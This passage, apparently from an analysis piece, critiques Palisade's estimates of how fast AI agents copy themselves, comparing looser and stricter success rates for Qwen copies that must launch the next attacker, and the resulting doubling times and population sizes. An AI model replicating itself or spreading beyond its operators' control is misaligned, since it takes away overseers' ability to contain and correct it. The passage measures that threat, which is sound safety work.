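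Estimates also go wrong when they count copies that cannot replicate. Palisade's main success rates include any copy that answered requests, but in one version of the experiment the agent also had to launch the next attacker itself. Under that stricter standard, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, or 6 percent, compared with 19 percent under the looser one. At 54 minutes per attempt, the lower success rate lengthens the estimated doubling time from 3.3 hours to 10 hours. Because the stricter rate is based on only two successes, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

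This problem is more severe for Palisade's simulated Opus population, because the copies Opus made in the experiment were Qwen models. If the original Opus agent keeps working and each Qwen copy succeeds 19 percent of the time, the same 12 hours produce about 65 copies instead of 13,000.
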